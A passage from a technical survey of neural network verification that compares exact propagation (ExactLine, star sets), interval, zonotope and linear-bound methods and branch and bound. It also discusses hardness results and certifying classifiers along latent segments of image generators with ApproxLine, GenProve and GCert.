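Most verifiers cover many more inputs than ExactLine because they propagate a full-dimensional input region through the network. Some represent the resulting set exactly, but it can break into an enormous number of parts. Others over-approximate it, and branch-and-bound verifiers then split the problem until the over-approximation is precise enough.

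### Exact propagation of polytopes

In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) follow a polytope of inputs through a network one layer at a time. An affine layer turns it into another polytope. At a ReLU layer with n neurons, they go through all 2^n combinations of on and off. For each combination, they take the part of the polytope where the neurons have those states and set the coordinates of the "off" neurons to zero. This gives up to 2^n polytopes, each of which goes through the next layer separately. Together, the final polytopes contain exactly the outputs the network can produce from the original polytope, so if any of them overlaps the set of unsafe outputs, the network is unsafe.

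The loan network is small enough to do this by hand. Let age vary from 20 to 30 and income from $30,000 to $50,000, independently of each other. This is the box with Q and R at opposite corners. Writing h₁ for the approval score and h₂ for the premium, the four combinations give:

| Approval neuron | Premium neuron | Part of the box | Range of h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | A narrow strip, from incomes of $31,000–33,100 at age 20 to $48,000–48,500 at age 30 | 0.46 to 2.7 |
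| On | Off | Incomes above the strip | 0.46 to 19 |
| Off | On | Incomes below the strip | 0.6 to 24 |
| Off | Off | None (it needs an age of nearly 33) | – |

The exact range of h₁ + h₂ on the box is therefore 0.46 to 24.

This method considers every combination, even if only a few occur in the polytope. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that it takes exponential time for any input region, even a segment. With three layers of ten neurons, the worst case is 1,024³ polytopes, or about a billion, whereas a segment splits into at most 11³ = 1,331 pieces.

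Star sets avoid most of the empty combinations. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, describe a set of images as

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is one fixed image, the v's are images that show the directions of change, and the coefficients α₁ to αₘ satisfy a list of linear inequalities. An affine layer changes c and the v's but leaves the inequalities alone. At a ReLU layer, the program takes one neuron at a time and works out the range of its input. If the neuron can be both on and off, the program makes two copies of the set, adds an inequality to each to fix the neuron's state, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the "off" copy.

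Only neurons that can switch cause a split, but N neurons can still produce 2^N sets. Finding the ranges is also slow, because each one requires solving linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints). Tran and colleagues estimate that at a hundredth of a second per program, finding all the ranges for one layer of 224 × 224 × 32 numbers would take about ten hours. They first compute rough ranges to rule out most neurons, then solve linear programs for the rest.

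### Why a segment is cheap

The number of parts depends heavily on the dimension of the set. If n flat boundaries cut a d-dimensional region, they make at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

parts, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For a layer of 50 neurons, this gives:

| Dimensions | Maximum number of parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
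| 50 or more | 2^50, or about 10^15 |

A boundary meets a segment in at most one point (unless the whole segment lies in it), so each neuron cuts at most one of the existing pieces. In two dimensions, a new boundary is a line that can cut many of the existing pieces.

A segment also stays easy to describe by its two endpoints. An affine layer moves them, and a cut leaves two shorter segments. A box over 784 pixels has 2^784 corners. A program can store the box as 784 intervals instead, but an affine layer usually tilts and stretches it, so the intervals no longer describe it exactly. Each cut then adds another inequality. The star-set method therefore needs linear programs to find a neuron's range, while ExactLine only compares the values at two endpoints.

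The star-set method gets all of this saving without ExactLine's formulas when its input is a segment. A segment is a star set with c = Q, a single direction v₁ = R − Q and a coefficient α between 0 and 1. On the loan segment, the approval neuron splits the star set at α = 1/3, and the premium neuron then splits only the part above 1/3, at α = 2/3. The result is the same three pieces that ExactLine finds. With only one coefficient, a layer of n neurons can split each piece into at most n + 1 pieces.

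### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

A verifier can avoid splitting by keeping one over-approximation of all possible values at each layer, which Albarghouthi calls abstraction-based verification. We can compare its main versions by bounding h₁ + h₂ on the loan segment, where the approval neuron receives 3α − 1 and the premium neuron receives 4 − 6α. The exact range is 1 to 4, because the sum is 4, 2, 1 and 2 at the four breakpoints.

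Interval propagation stores only the lowest and highest value for each neuron, so it doesn't record which values occur together. The approval score is between 0 and 2 and the premium is between 0 and 4, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 6. The sum can't reach 6, because the approval score is highest at R and the premium is highest at Q.

Linear bounds keep some of this information by expressing each neuron's limits in terms of the input. If a neuron's input z can range from l below zero to u above zero, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the limits

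s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where s can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier carries these expressions through the layers and computes their smallest and largest values at the end. DeepPoly and CROWN are two well-known methods of this kind. With s = 0 on the loan segment, h₁ is between 0 and 2α, and h₂ is between 0 and 4 − 4α. The sum is therefore between 0 and 4 − 2α, which gives a range of 0 to 4.

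The upper limit is now exact, and better slopes can fix the lower one. With s = 1 for the approval neuron and s = 1/2 for the premium neuron, the lower limit is

(3α − 1) + ½(4 − 6α) = 1,

which is the true minimum. Newer methods such as α-CROWN search for good slopes automatically. (The α in its name refers to these slopes, not to a position on a line.)

A zonotope is a symmetric polytope defined by a centre and a list of directions, each scaled by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. When a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, a common method encloses its graph between two parallel lines and adds a new direction for the gap between them. On the loan segment, this puts h₁ between 2α − 2/3 and 2α, and h₂ between 8/3 − 4α and 4 − 4α. Their sum is between 2 − 2α and 4 − 2α, so the range is again 0 to 4.

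The differences are much larger in real networks. Tran and colleagues took 100 images of handwritten digits and let each of the brightest pixels, about 15 to 25 per image, independently take any value in a narrow range near black. With zonotopes, they couldn't prove robustness for any of the three networks they tested. On their medium network, with the most pixels and the widest range, they proved 38 of the 100 cases with DeepPoly's linear bounds and 88 with an over-approximate version of their own star sets. They re-implemented the competing methods in their own software, so the original programs might have done somewhat better.

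Zonotopes were also slow in one of these tests because every switching neuron added a variable. They took 93 seconds, compared with 0.3 for DeepPoly and 0.74 for star sets. *NNV* (2020), a paper on the software used in these tests, describes zonotopes as generally very fast but very conservative, and says they are usually more efficient only for very small input sets.

### Looser bounds and a larger question

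ExactLine usually addresses a narrower question than these methods, so comparing them can easily overstate its advantage. The table below gives the range of h₁ + h₂ that each method finds on the segment and on the box.

| Method | Segment from Q to R | Box spanned by Q and R |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 to 4 | 0.46 to 24 |
| Linear bounds with s = 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 24 |
| Zonotopes | 0 to 4 | −1.7 to 24 |
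| Intervals | 0 to 6 | 0 to 43 |

The maximum rises from 4 for the exact segment to 43 for intervals on the box. About half of this increase comes from inputs that are in the box but not on the segment, such as a thirty-year-old who earns $30,000 and pays a premium of 24. No improvement in the verifier can bring the maximum below 24, because the network produces that output for this applicant. The rest of the increase, from 24 to 43, comes from loose bounds. Intervals add this applicant's premium to the approval score of 19 that a twenty-year-old earning $50,000 would get, although no single applicant has both.

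The right maximum is 4 for an applicant who expects to follow the line from Q to R, but 24 for a lender who wants a limit covering everyone in those age and income ranges.

A larger region also tends to make the bounds looser. The upper line for a ReLU is furthest from the true function at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). For the approval neuron, this gap is 0.67 on the segment, where its input runs from −1 to 2, and 9.2 on the box, where its input runs from −18 to 19. The linear bounds still find the exact maximum on the box, but only because it is at a corner where the lines for both neurons touch the true function. In a deep network, the gaps from thousands of neurons can accumulate over the layers.

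### Branch and bound

When an over-approximation can't show whether a property holds, a branch-and-bound verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. It discards the cases it can prove and keeps dividing the others. It also tests individual inputs and stops if it finds a counterexample.

Suppose we want to prove that h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5 on the loan segment. Intervals give a minimum of 0, which is too low to prove this. If we split the segment at α = 1/2, the premium is at least 1 on the left half and the approval score is at least 0.5 on the right half. One split therefore proves the property, even with the crudest bounds and without finding either breakpoint.

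Proving a property takes more splits when it holds by a smaller margin. To prove that the sum is at least 0.9, we must halve until the stretch around α = 2/3 is 1/32 long. If we try to prove that the sum is at least 1, its exact minimum, halving with interval bounds never finishes, because 2/3 is never a cutting point and the bound on the stretch around it stays slightly below 1.

Splitting on the neurons' states avoids this problem. If the approval neuron is off, α is at most 1/3 and the sum is at least 2. If both neurons are on, α is between 1/3 and 2/3 and the sum is 3 − 3α, which is at least 1. If only the approval neuron is on, α is at least 2/3 and the sum is 3α − 1, which is also at least 1. These cases are ExactLine's three pieces. A network has finitely many neurons and is affine once their states are fixed, so a verifier that splits this way and solves the remaining linear problems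 always finishes. But it doesn't have to split every neuron. With the better slopes from α-CROWN, the linear bounds prove a minimum of 1 on this segment without any splits.

Splitting neurons is also more practical for images than splitting the input, since halving every coordinate of a 784-pixel box once would make 2^784 smaller boxes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN first among thirteen tools. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, improves them by gradient ascent, and includes the constraints from each split when it next computes bounds. For smaller networks, it can also use an exact optimisation solver.

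### Must the running time grow with the number of inputs?

The worst-case running time of listing every linear region has the number of inputs, d, in the exponent. Branch and bound works far better in practice, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than listing in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis implies that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables.

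Let N be the size of the network's description. For any fixed number of ReLU layers, the paper shows that no algorithm can decide whether some input gives a positive output in time

ρ(d) · N^(o(d)),

where ρ can be any function and o(d) means an exponent that grows more slowly than d. An algorithm that took 2^d · N³ steps would be very useful for networks with ten inputs, but this result rules it out. The number of inputs has to stay in the exponent of N.

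For one ReLU layer, the proof uses a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Each node gets a number from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which no two pairs have the same sum. The network built from the graph has one input per colour. Its output gains at most one point for each input that matches the number of a node of its colour, and at most one point for each pair of inputs whose sum matches that of two connected nodes. With three colours, the output reaches 6 if three such nodes exist and otherwise never exceeds 5. Finding these nodes is known to require a running time whose exponent grows with k, so checking the network does too.

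The problem is difficult because the k inputs can be chosen independently. On a line, α determines all of them, so a verifier only has to check the combinations on that line. But the paper also shows that even with a single input, the exponent has to grow with the number of layers.

The networks in this proof have carefully chosen weights, but adding a little random noise to the weights does not make exact verification easy in general when there are many inputs, even though noise removed most of the pieces from Hanin and Rolnick's sawtooth network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. It shows that no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every such network unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which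 most computer scientists doubt.

The network in this proof represents a 3-SAT problem with m clauses. Either the problem has a solution, or at least a tenth of its clauses are unsatisfied whatever values the variables take. The network's maximum output is at least m/60, or about 0.017m, above a threshold in one case and at least that far below it in the other. The noise changes the output by less than 0.015m on average, and the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). The gap grows as fast as the effect of the noise, so larger problems don't become easier.

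The network has one more input than there are variables. Its single hidden layer of 4m + 1 neurons divides any line into at most 4m + 2 pieces, so this difficulty does not arise on a line. Both papers are about worst cases, and the paper on noise says it makes no claim about typical trained networks.

### A modern verifier with α as its only input

These results help to explain why a segment is easier than a box, but they don't show that we need ExactLine to analyse one. We could give the segment to a modern complete verifier instead. If the network's first affine layer computes Wx + b, then on the segment it computes

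W(Q + α(R − Q)) + b = αW(R − Q) + (WQ + b).

This is an affine layer with one input. In the loan network, the inputs to the two neurons would be 3α − 1 and −6α + 4. The rest of the network stays the same, and the input region is the interval from 0 to 1. Any verifier that accepts a box as its input region can analyze this network and split on α.

Such a verifier could be faster than ExactLine for checking a single property. ExactLine has to compute every piece, often thousands of them, even if the label never changes. A branch-and-bound verifier can prove the label stays the same as soon as its lower bound on the margin is above zero, perhaps after cutting the line into a few dozen stretches. As the stretches get shorter, fewer neurons switch within each one. If none do, the linear bounds are exact there, apart from rounding.

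α,β-CROWN also supports tanh and transformers, which ExactLine can't analyse exactly. On a single input, the curved parts of these networks are less of an obstacle, because the verifier can keep shortening the stretches until the bounds are tight enough. This gives a proof about the whole line without an exact list of pieces, provided the margin is large enough to leave some room for the bounds.

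The competition rankings are only weak evidence for how well this would work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 25 benchmarks. In 2026, a tool's final score was the sum of its normalised scores over all the benchmarks, so first place indicates broad strength rather than speed on one input. The 2026 benchmarks include ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, few compared with an image, but a verifier can still have to split in all five directions.

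The ImageStar experiments on the ImageNet classifiers VGG16 and VGG19 are closer to the question, because their input sets really did have one parameter. Tran and colleagues took photographs of bell peppers and used an attack called DeepFool to make altered copies that the network misclassified. They then verified images of the form

original + (l + δ) · (altered − original),

where l is fixed and δ varies from 0 to at most 0.0000001 or 0.0000002. Each set is a segment on the line between the two images, but an extremely short one. Covering the whole line would take at least five million of them.

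For one photograph, they tried six values of l and both lengths on each network. The exact method proved VGG16 robust on all twelve segments, taking a little over a minute for each, and the over-approximation did the same slightly faster. Both methods proved VGG19 robust on eight segments. On the other four, the exact method found misclassified images, including one that VGG19 labelled a strawberry, while the over-approximation returned "unknown".

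| Network | Segments | Proved by both methods | Violation found by the exact method only | Exact time (seconds) | Over-approximate time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 64–68 | 59–61 |
| VGG19 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 67–1,770 | 63–201 |

This supports using over-approximation on a line, since it succeeded without splitting wherever the property was true. A branch-and-bound verifier would also look for counterexamples in the remaining cases. But these segments were so short that few neurons could have changed state along them, and the result may not carry over to a line from a black image to a photograph. In one case, halfway between the original and the altered image, doubling the segment's length increased the time for exact analysis of VGG19 from 234 to 1,770 seconds.

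Tran and colleagues concluded that the size of the input set affects performance more than anything else, and that all methods, including theirs, can handle large networks only for small sets. On VGG19, their program spent most of its time on max pooling and ReLU layers, where it solved many linear programs to find ranges. With one parameter, it could have read those ranges off the two endpoints. ExactLine took over an hour on its largest ImageNet networks but covered much longer lines. The computers and inputs were different, so we can't use these times to measure how much faster ExactLine is, but they suggest that a general method does a lot of unnecessary work when it ignores that there is only one parameter.

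Using α as the input also avoids a rounding problem. VNN-LIB 2.0, the format the competition introduced in 2026 for stating properties, allows linear constraints, so we could instead keep all the original inputs and require them to lie on the line. But a point computed as Q + α(R − Q) in floating point is usually slightly off the line, and the competition checks a counterexample's input with no tolerance. With α as the only input, any number from 0 to 1 is valid. The competition does allow an error of 0.0001 in the output constraints. A counterexample that needs this allowance gets full points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

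Some tasks need more than a verifier's yes-or-no answer. Integrated gradients require the gradient on every piece, and counting the pieces requires finding all of them, so none of ExactLine's work is wasted in either case. Locating every label change requires less than this but more than a yes-or-no answer. ExactLine gives the exact positions directly. A verifier that splits on α could narrow each change to a tiny stretch, but it would also have to prove that the label changes only once within that stretch.

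Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest combining the two approaches by running ExactLine on lines inside a full-dimensional region before starting a slower complete verifier. A counterexample on any of the lines would immediately disprove the property being verified. If there were none, the complete verifier would still have to check the rest of the region.

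## What can be proved when a line passes through an image generator?

Blending two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure in the middle, so a proof about that line covers many unrealistic images. Moving along a line between two inputs of an image generator can instead produce realistic images the whole way. A verifier can then prove that a classifier gives the same answer for all of them, but the proof doesn't cover photographs the generator can't make.

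### A straight line that becomes a turning head

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The set of all possible latent vectors is its latent space. One way to get a generator is to train an autoencoder and use its decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used decoders that turn 32 or 64 numbers into a 64×64-pixel colour picture of a face.

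A decoder trained on many faces tends to produce plausible faces at points between two latent vectors. Mirman and colleagues encoded a photograph of a head and its mirror image, in which the head faces the other way. Along the segment between the two latent vectors, the decoder produced images of the head at intermediate angles. The segment therefore approximates turning a head in a photograph, for which there is no simple formula.

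A piecewise-linear decoder maps the latent segment to a chain of straight pieces in image space. A decoder followed by a classifier is one deeper network, so ExactLine can analyse the two together. Q and R are now latent vectors, and α is the position between them.

### Why a single convex set fails

Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds all enclose the network's possible values in convex sets. A convex set that contains the first and last images on the path also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which here shows two half-transparent heads facing opposite ways. If the classifier gives the wrong answer for that average, the verifier can't prove the property, however tightly the set fits.

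A three-pixel image is enough to show the problem. Suppose a generator moves a bright dot from left to right as α goes from 0 to 1:

left = ReLU(1 − 2α)

right = ReLU(2α − 1)

middle = 1 − left − right

The image starts as (1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 0) halfway and ends as (0, 0, 1). Let a classifier's score for "two dots" be the smaller of the left and right pixels, which a ReLU network can compute as left − ReLU(left − right). This score is zero along the whole path because at least one of those pixels is always dark. But a convex set that contains the whole path must also contain the average of the two end images, (0.5, 0, 0.5), which scores 0.5. A verifier that uses one such set for the whole path can't prove an upper bound below 0.5.

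Splitting the segment at α = 1/2 solves this. The right pixel is dark throughout the first half and the left pixel throughout the second, so linear bounds prove a score of zero on each half. A branch-and-bound verifier that splits on α would use many small convex sets, so the argument about averages doesn't rule it out. Mirman and colleagues compared their method with zonotopes that covered the whole path at once, which is a weaker baseline than a verifier that splits.

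*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) uses zonotopes, a type of convex set, to bound how fast a generator's image can change as its latent vector moves. With a similar bound for the classifier, checking samples on a latent segment could be enough to prove a result for the whole segment, provided the combined bound isn't too loose.

### Too many pieces to store

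Exact analysis can follow a bent path, but it has to store every straight piece. Mirman and colleagues accept Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the number of pieces is manageable in classifiers, but they expect decoders to be harder. Images of a turning head form a path that is far from straight, and they expect better generators to break it into more pieces. They call the number of pieces the model's "generative resolution".

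A picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels contains 12,288 numbers, which take about 49 kilobytes in single precision. Storing the pictures at 100,000 breakpoints would take 4.9 of the 12 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card used in these experiments, and some of the other layers are larger than the picture.

### Replacing short pieces with boxes

Mirman and colleagues' method, ApproxLine, saves memory by giving up exactness on some of the shortest pieces. It follows the segment through the layers as ExactLine does, but before each convolutional layer it replaces each run of short neighbouring pieces with a box. It uses interval propagation for those boxes from then on and keeps the remaining pieces exact.

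The method is sound because each box contains all the points of the pieces it replaces. Without boxes, it is the same as ExactLine, and if it replaces the whole segment with a box at the start, it is ordinary interval propagation.

Two settings control how much the program approximates. In the main experiment on faces, only about the shortest 2% of pieces could go into boxes, and one box could replace at most about 1% of the points in a chain. The program did not approximate chains of up to 1,000 points. If it ran out of memory, it started again with looser settings that allowed 50% more pieces to go into boxes and made the boxes slightly larger. Many verifiers start with a rough approximation and refine it. This program started with the precise settings, which saved time because memory ran out only occasionally.

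### Adding probabilities

Sometimes a property fails on part of the line, and we want to know how large that part is. Suppose we choose α uniformly at random from 0 to 1. ApproxLine gives each piece of the line a weight equal to the probability that α falls on it. When a neuron splits a piece, ApproxLine divides the piece's weight in proportion to the lengths of the new pieces. When it merges several pieces into a box, it gives the box the sum of their weights.

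Every point on a piece is equally likely, so the program can compute exactly what fraction has the desired property. For a box, it tracks only the total probability, not how that probability is spread inside. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot and Monerau (2012) had already developed a general framework for such analyses that treats a program's random behaviour separately from the rest.

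ApproxLine computes a lower bound on the probability by adding the exact contribution from the pieces to the weights of all boxes that lie entirely inside the desired set. The upper bound also includes the weights of boxes that are only partly inside. The gap between the two bounds is the total weight of the boxes that cross the edge of the set, so a loose box does not widen the gap if it is well away from that edge.

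Mirman and colleagues give an example with two-pixel images. The decoder produces a chain through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), whose four pieces have weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The second piece is less than a quarter as long as the first but has the same weight, because a piece's weight is its share of the latent segment, not the distance between the images at its ends.

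The classifier begins with a ReLU layer. The first and third pieces cross zero in the first coordinate at their midpoints, so the layer cuts both in half and leaves six pieces:

| Piece after the ReLU layer | Weight |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

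The first five pieces are close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with a box of weight 0.6, whose first coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and whose second runs from 2 to 4.5. It now stores four points instead of seven, two for the box and two for the remaining piece.

The last layer computes the scores of two classes, and the first class scores higher everywhere in the box. At one point on the remaining piece the scores are 2.75 and 3, so the first class doesn't score higher on all of it. Counting only the box gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the probability that the first class scores higher. The piece begins at (1, 4.5), a corner of the box, so the first class scores higher on at least some of it. Counting the whole piece as well gives an upper bound of 1.

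We can get the exact probability by finding the point on the piece where the two scores are equal. If that point were halfway along, for example, the first class would win with a probability of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Using a box loses no precision in this case, because the first class wins on all five of the pieces that the box replaced.

### A test on celebrity faces

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". Their decoder had 74,128 neurons, and a second network with 24,676 neurons detected the attributes. They chose 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person with the same 40 labels, and encoded both photographs. For each attribute, they bounded the fraction of the latent segment on which the detector gave the same answer as at the start.

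| Method | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLine | Certain | Average gap between bounds below 0.002, in under 30 seconds |
| Exact analysis | Certain | Often ran out of graphics memory |
| Sampling | 99.99% confidence | Often ran out of time |
| HZono, a zonotope variant | Certain | Fastest, but proved nothing |

ApproxLine clearly did best, but the scoring exaggerates its lead. Any method that ran out of memory or took longer than 60 seconds received bounds of 0 and 1, which give no information. A sampler has usually narrowed the bounds considerably after 60 seconds, but it still received 0 and 1 if its interval was wider than 0.002, a target that Mirman and colleagues chose to match their own best result.

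Reaching that target with 99.99% confidence takes about 5,000 samples if they all give the same answer, and about 3.8 million if they are evenly split between two answers. In the evenly split case, an interval five times as wide would need only about 150,000 samples and would be good enough for many purposes. Exact analysis might also have done better if the program had split the segment whenever memory ran low, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's does, though perhaps not within a minute.

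A second test used handwritten digits from MNIST, which left enough memory to try two more precise kinds of zonotope. Neither could prove anything about any of the 100 pairs. Exact analysis finished every time and gave perfect answers, but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. So on networks where exact analysis fits in memory, the only benefit of the boxes is speed.

### Turning heads and added moustaches

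For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders. None of CelebA's attributes describes the direction a person faces, so the detector's answers should stay the same as the head turns. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, the answers for 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct along the whole segment. The answers for the other attributes did change somewhere on the segment, so loose bounds didn't cause those failures. Each computation took less than 50 seconds, and the upper and lower bounds on the fraction of correct answers differed by less than 0.000003.

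They also added a moustache to a face by moving its latent vector along a direction that corresponds to having a moustache, which they computed from about 80,000 training images. They proved that an attribute detector stayed correct along the whole segment for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young". For "no beard", the detector was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. Sampling would need more than two billion images to get an interval that narrow with 99.99% confidence.

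These bounds describe two particular networks very precisely, but we can learn much less from them about faces. Each of the two experiments used only one face. The percentage also gives every point on the segment equal weight, though the corresponding faces may not be equally common. When the detector's output is no longer "no beard", we don't know whether the detector or the decoder is at fault. Many men with moustaches also have beards, so the decoder may have added a little beard along with the moustache.

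Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. A user who trusts either the generator or the detector can use the method to test the other. Someone who trusts neither can still check whether the two agree.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents GenProve, the method's successor. It offers the same two kinds of guarantee, covering either every image on the segment or a fraction of them. The paper also adds age and hair colour to the list of changes.

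### One direction for each kind of change

In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) raise three objections to GenProve's use of a segment between two photographs. First, we may not have a second photograph, such as one of the same dog lying down instead of standing. Second, the segment may include changes we don't want, so that a face turns and also appears to change gender. Third, the images in between may not be intermediate ones. Between a picture and a copy rotated by 30°, the generator might produce one rotated by 90°.

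The GCert system starts from one image and moves its latent vector z in a chosen direction. To find useful directions, it computes the generator's Jacobian at z, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. A matrix factorisation then separates directions that noticeably change the image from those that barely affect it, and makes the useful ones perpendicular to one another. For one collection of face photographs, this gave about 35 directions.

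GCert can also change only part of a picture, such as the eyes. It takes a direction that changes the eyes and keeps only the component that has almost no effect on the rest of the image.

But the Jacobian describes the generator only near z. In a piecewise-linear generator it can change at every breakpoint, so a direction that affects only the eyes at first may start to affect the nose further along. Yuan and colleagues show examples in which the changes stay separate, but the calculation at z doesn't guarantee that they will.

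To make images change gradually, they add a penalty when training the generator. It compares the image a fraction γ of the way between two latent vectors z₁ and z₂ with the pixel blend

γG(z₂) + (1 − γ)G(z₁),

where G is the generator. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in place of the plus, as does the sample code on the project's page, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*. This looks like a slip, because at γ = 0 it would penalise the generator for producing its own starting image.)

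The penalty makes the path straighter, which probably makes it easier to verify, but it also pushes the images along the path towards the double exposures that a generator is supposed to avoid. The usual training objective counteracts this by rewarding realistic images, so the result is a compromise. Too strong a penalty would defeat the purpose of using a generator.

### Exact results with GCert

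Yuan and colleagues combined GCert with ExactLine to test four handwritten-digit classifiers. Generators usually end with a smooth function that keeps pixel values in the valid range. The researchers replaced this function with two ReLUs to keep the whole network piecewise-linear. For each of 100 test images, they measured how far the digit could rotate, shift or change size before the classifier's answer changed.

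| Classifier | Rotation | Shift (pixels) | Change of size | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 | 32% | 0.98 |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 | 39% | 1.76 |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 | 44% | 3.86 |
| Same, trained with altered images too | 90.0° | 9.3 | 51% | 3.85 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that convolutional layers, greater depth and training on altered images all improve robustness. Each conclusion comes from comparing only two networks, so it is suggestive at best. The running times are more informative, since less than four seconds per image is fast for a complete verifier.

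A proof that a digit keeps its label under every rotation up to 30° also requires the segment to contain all those rotations and nothing else. Yuan and colleagues argue that this follows from their definition of continuity, which requires the image to change roughly in proportion to the distance moved in latent space. But a path can meet this requirement and still pass through images that aren't rotations of the original. Their main evidence is a test of 10,000 sampled images, all of which stayed within the intended range of rotation, shift, size or slant. The claim that the segment represents rotation therefore rests on samples, although the proof about the segment itself is exact.

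The same issue affects the comparison between GCert and DeepG, a verifier that computes lower and upper limits for each pixel under a geometric change. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the average distance between the limits was 0.120 with DeepG and 0.075 with GCert, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Some of this difference arises because DeepG over-approximates, which makes its limits wider than necessary. But DeepG's limits cover all the true rotations, while GCert's cover only the generator's versions of them. If the generator leaves some rotations out, that will also make GCert's limits narrower.

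For faces, they used GenProve to study a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They changed one photograph in each of 100 pairs and bounded the percentage of altered images for which the network kept its original answer:

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
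| Eyes closed or opened, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The bounds are much wider than in Mirman and colleagues' experiments, but narrow enough to show that this network relies heavily on the eyes. Yuan and colleagues also used GCert to generate face images of 256 by 256 pixels, but said these were too large for the verifiers available at the time.

### Images the generator never makes

A proof about a latent segment may not cover the original photograph. An autoencoder rebuilds an image only approximately, so the path starts at the reconstruction. A classifier could be right about every image on the path and still misclassify the photograph. We can easily check this by running the classifier on the photograph, but the generator fails to reproduce many other real photographs of the same head.

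Yuan and colleagues consider an attacker who fools a face recogniser by opening a person's eyes, when the generator was trained only on closed eyes. They reply that no verifier covers changes outside the set it was given, and that users can train the generator further on the changes that concern them. They report that a few dozen images are usually enough to add a new kind of change.

This is a fair reply, but the limits of a generator are harder to see than those of a pixel box. We can test whether a photograph is inside a box by comparing pixel values, but it is hard to list the images a generator can't produce. A user who reads that a classifier is "robust to head turning" may assume that the proof covers real heads, not just generated ones.

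Some researchers define the property they want to prove in terms of the generator. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues define robustness relative to a statistical model of how inputs arise, which they consider reasonable because methods for learning such models have improved quickly. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) check a perception network on all the images a generator makes over an interval of its latent space, and call the resulting property "global correctness". Both guarantees depend on how accurately the generator models real inputs.

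This problem affects counterexamples less. If the classifier fails somewhere on the segment, the verifier can produce the image for a person to inspect. If it is a convincing picture of the same face, the classifier has made a real mistake, even if the generator has other faults. If the image is a blur or shows a different person, the fault is in the generator. A proof that the classifier never fails cannot be checked as simply.

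ExactLine also can't exactly analyse many current image generators, because they are diffusion models, which build an image over many steps and usually contain attention or smooth activation functions. Verifiers that use over-approximations can handle more kinds of generator. In 2025, Giacomarra, Hosseini and Paoletti used neural network verification to find regions of latent space where every output meets a given requirement, for both diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (generators trained to fool a second network that is trained to detect fakes). Their generators produce plans instead of test images for a classifier. A system that carries out only plans from the certified regions never uses an output that the proof didn't cover, so the objection about missing images doesn't apply.

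## What have piece counts along lines shown about adversarial examples?

Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to test a well-known explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. They found that the straight line from an image to its altered copy crosses many linear regions, and concluded that the explanation is false. But their counts refute only a strong version of the explanation, which its proposers probably never held.

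### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that lies within a small distance ε of a correctly classified input but gets the wrong label. The distance measure is part of the definition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Below, ε limits the change to each pixel separately.

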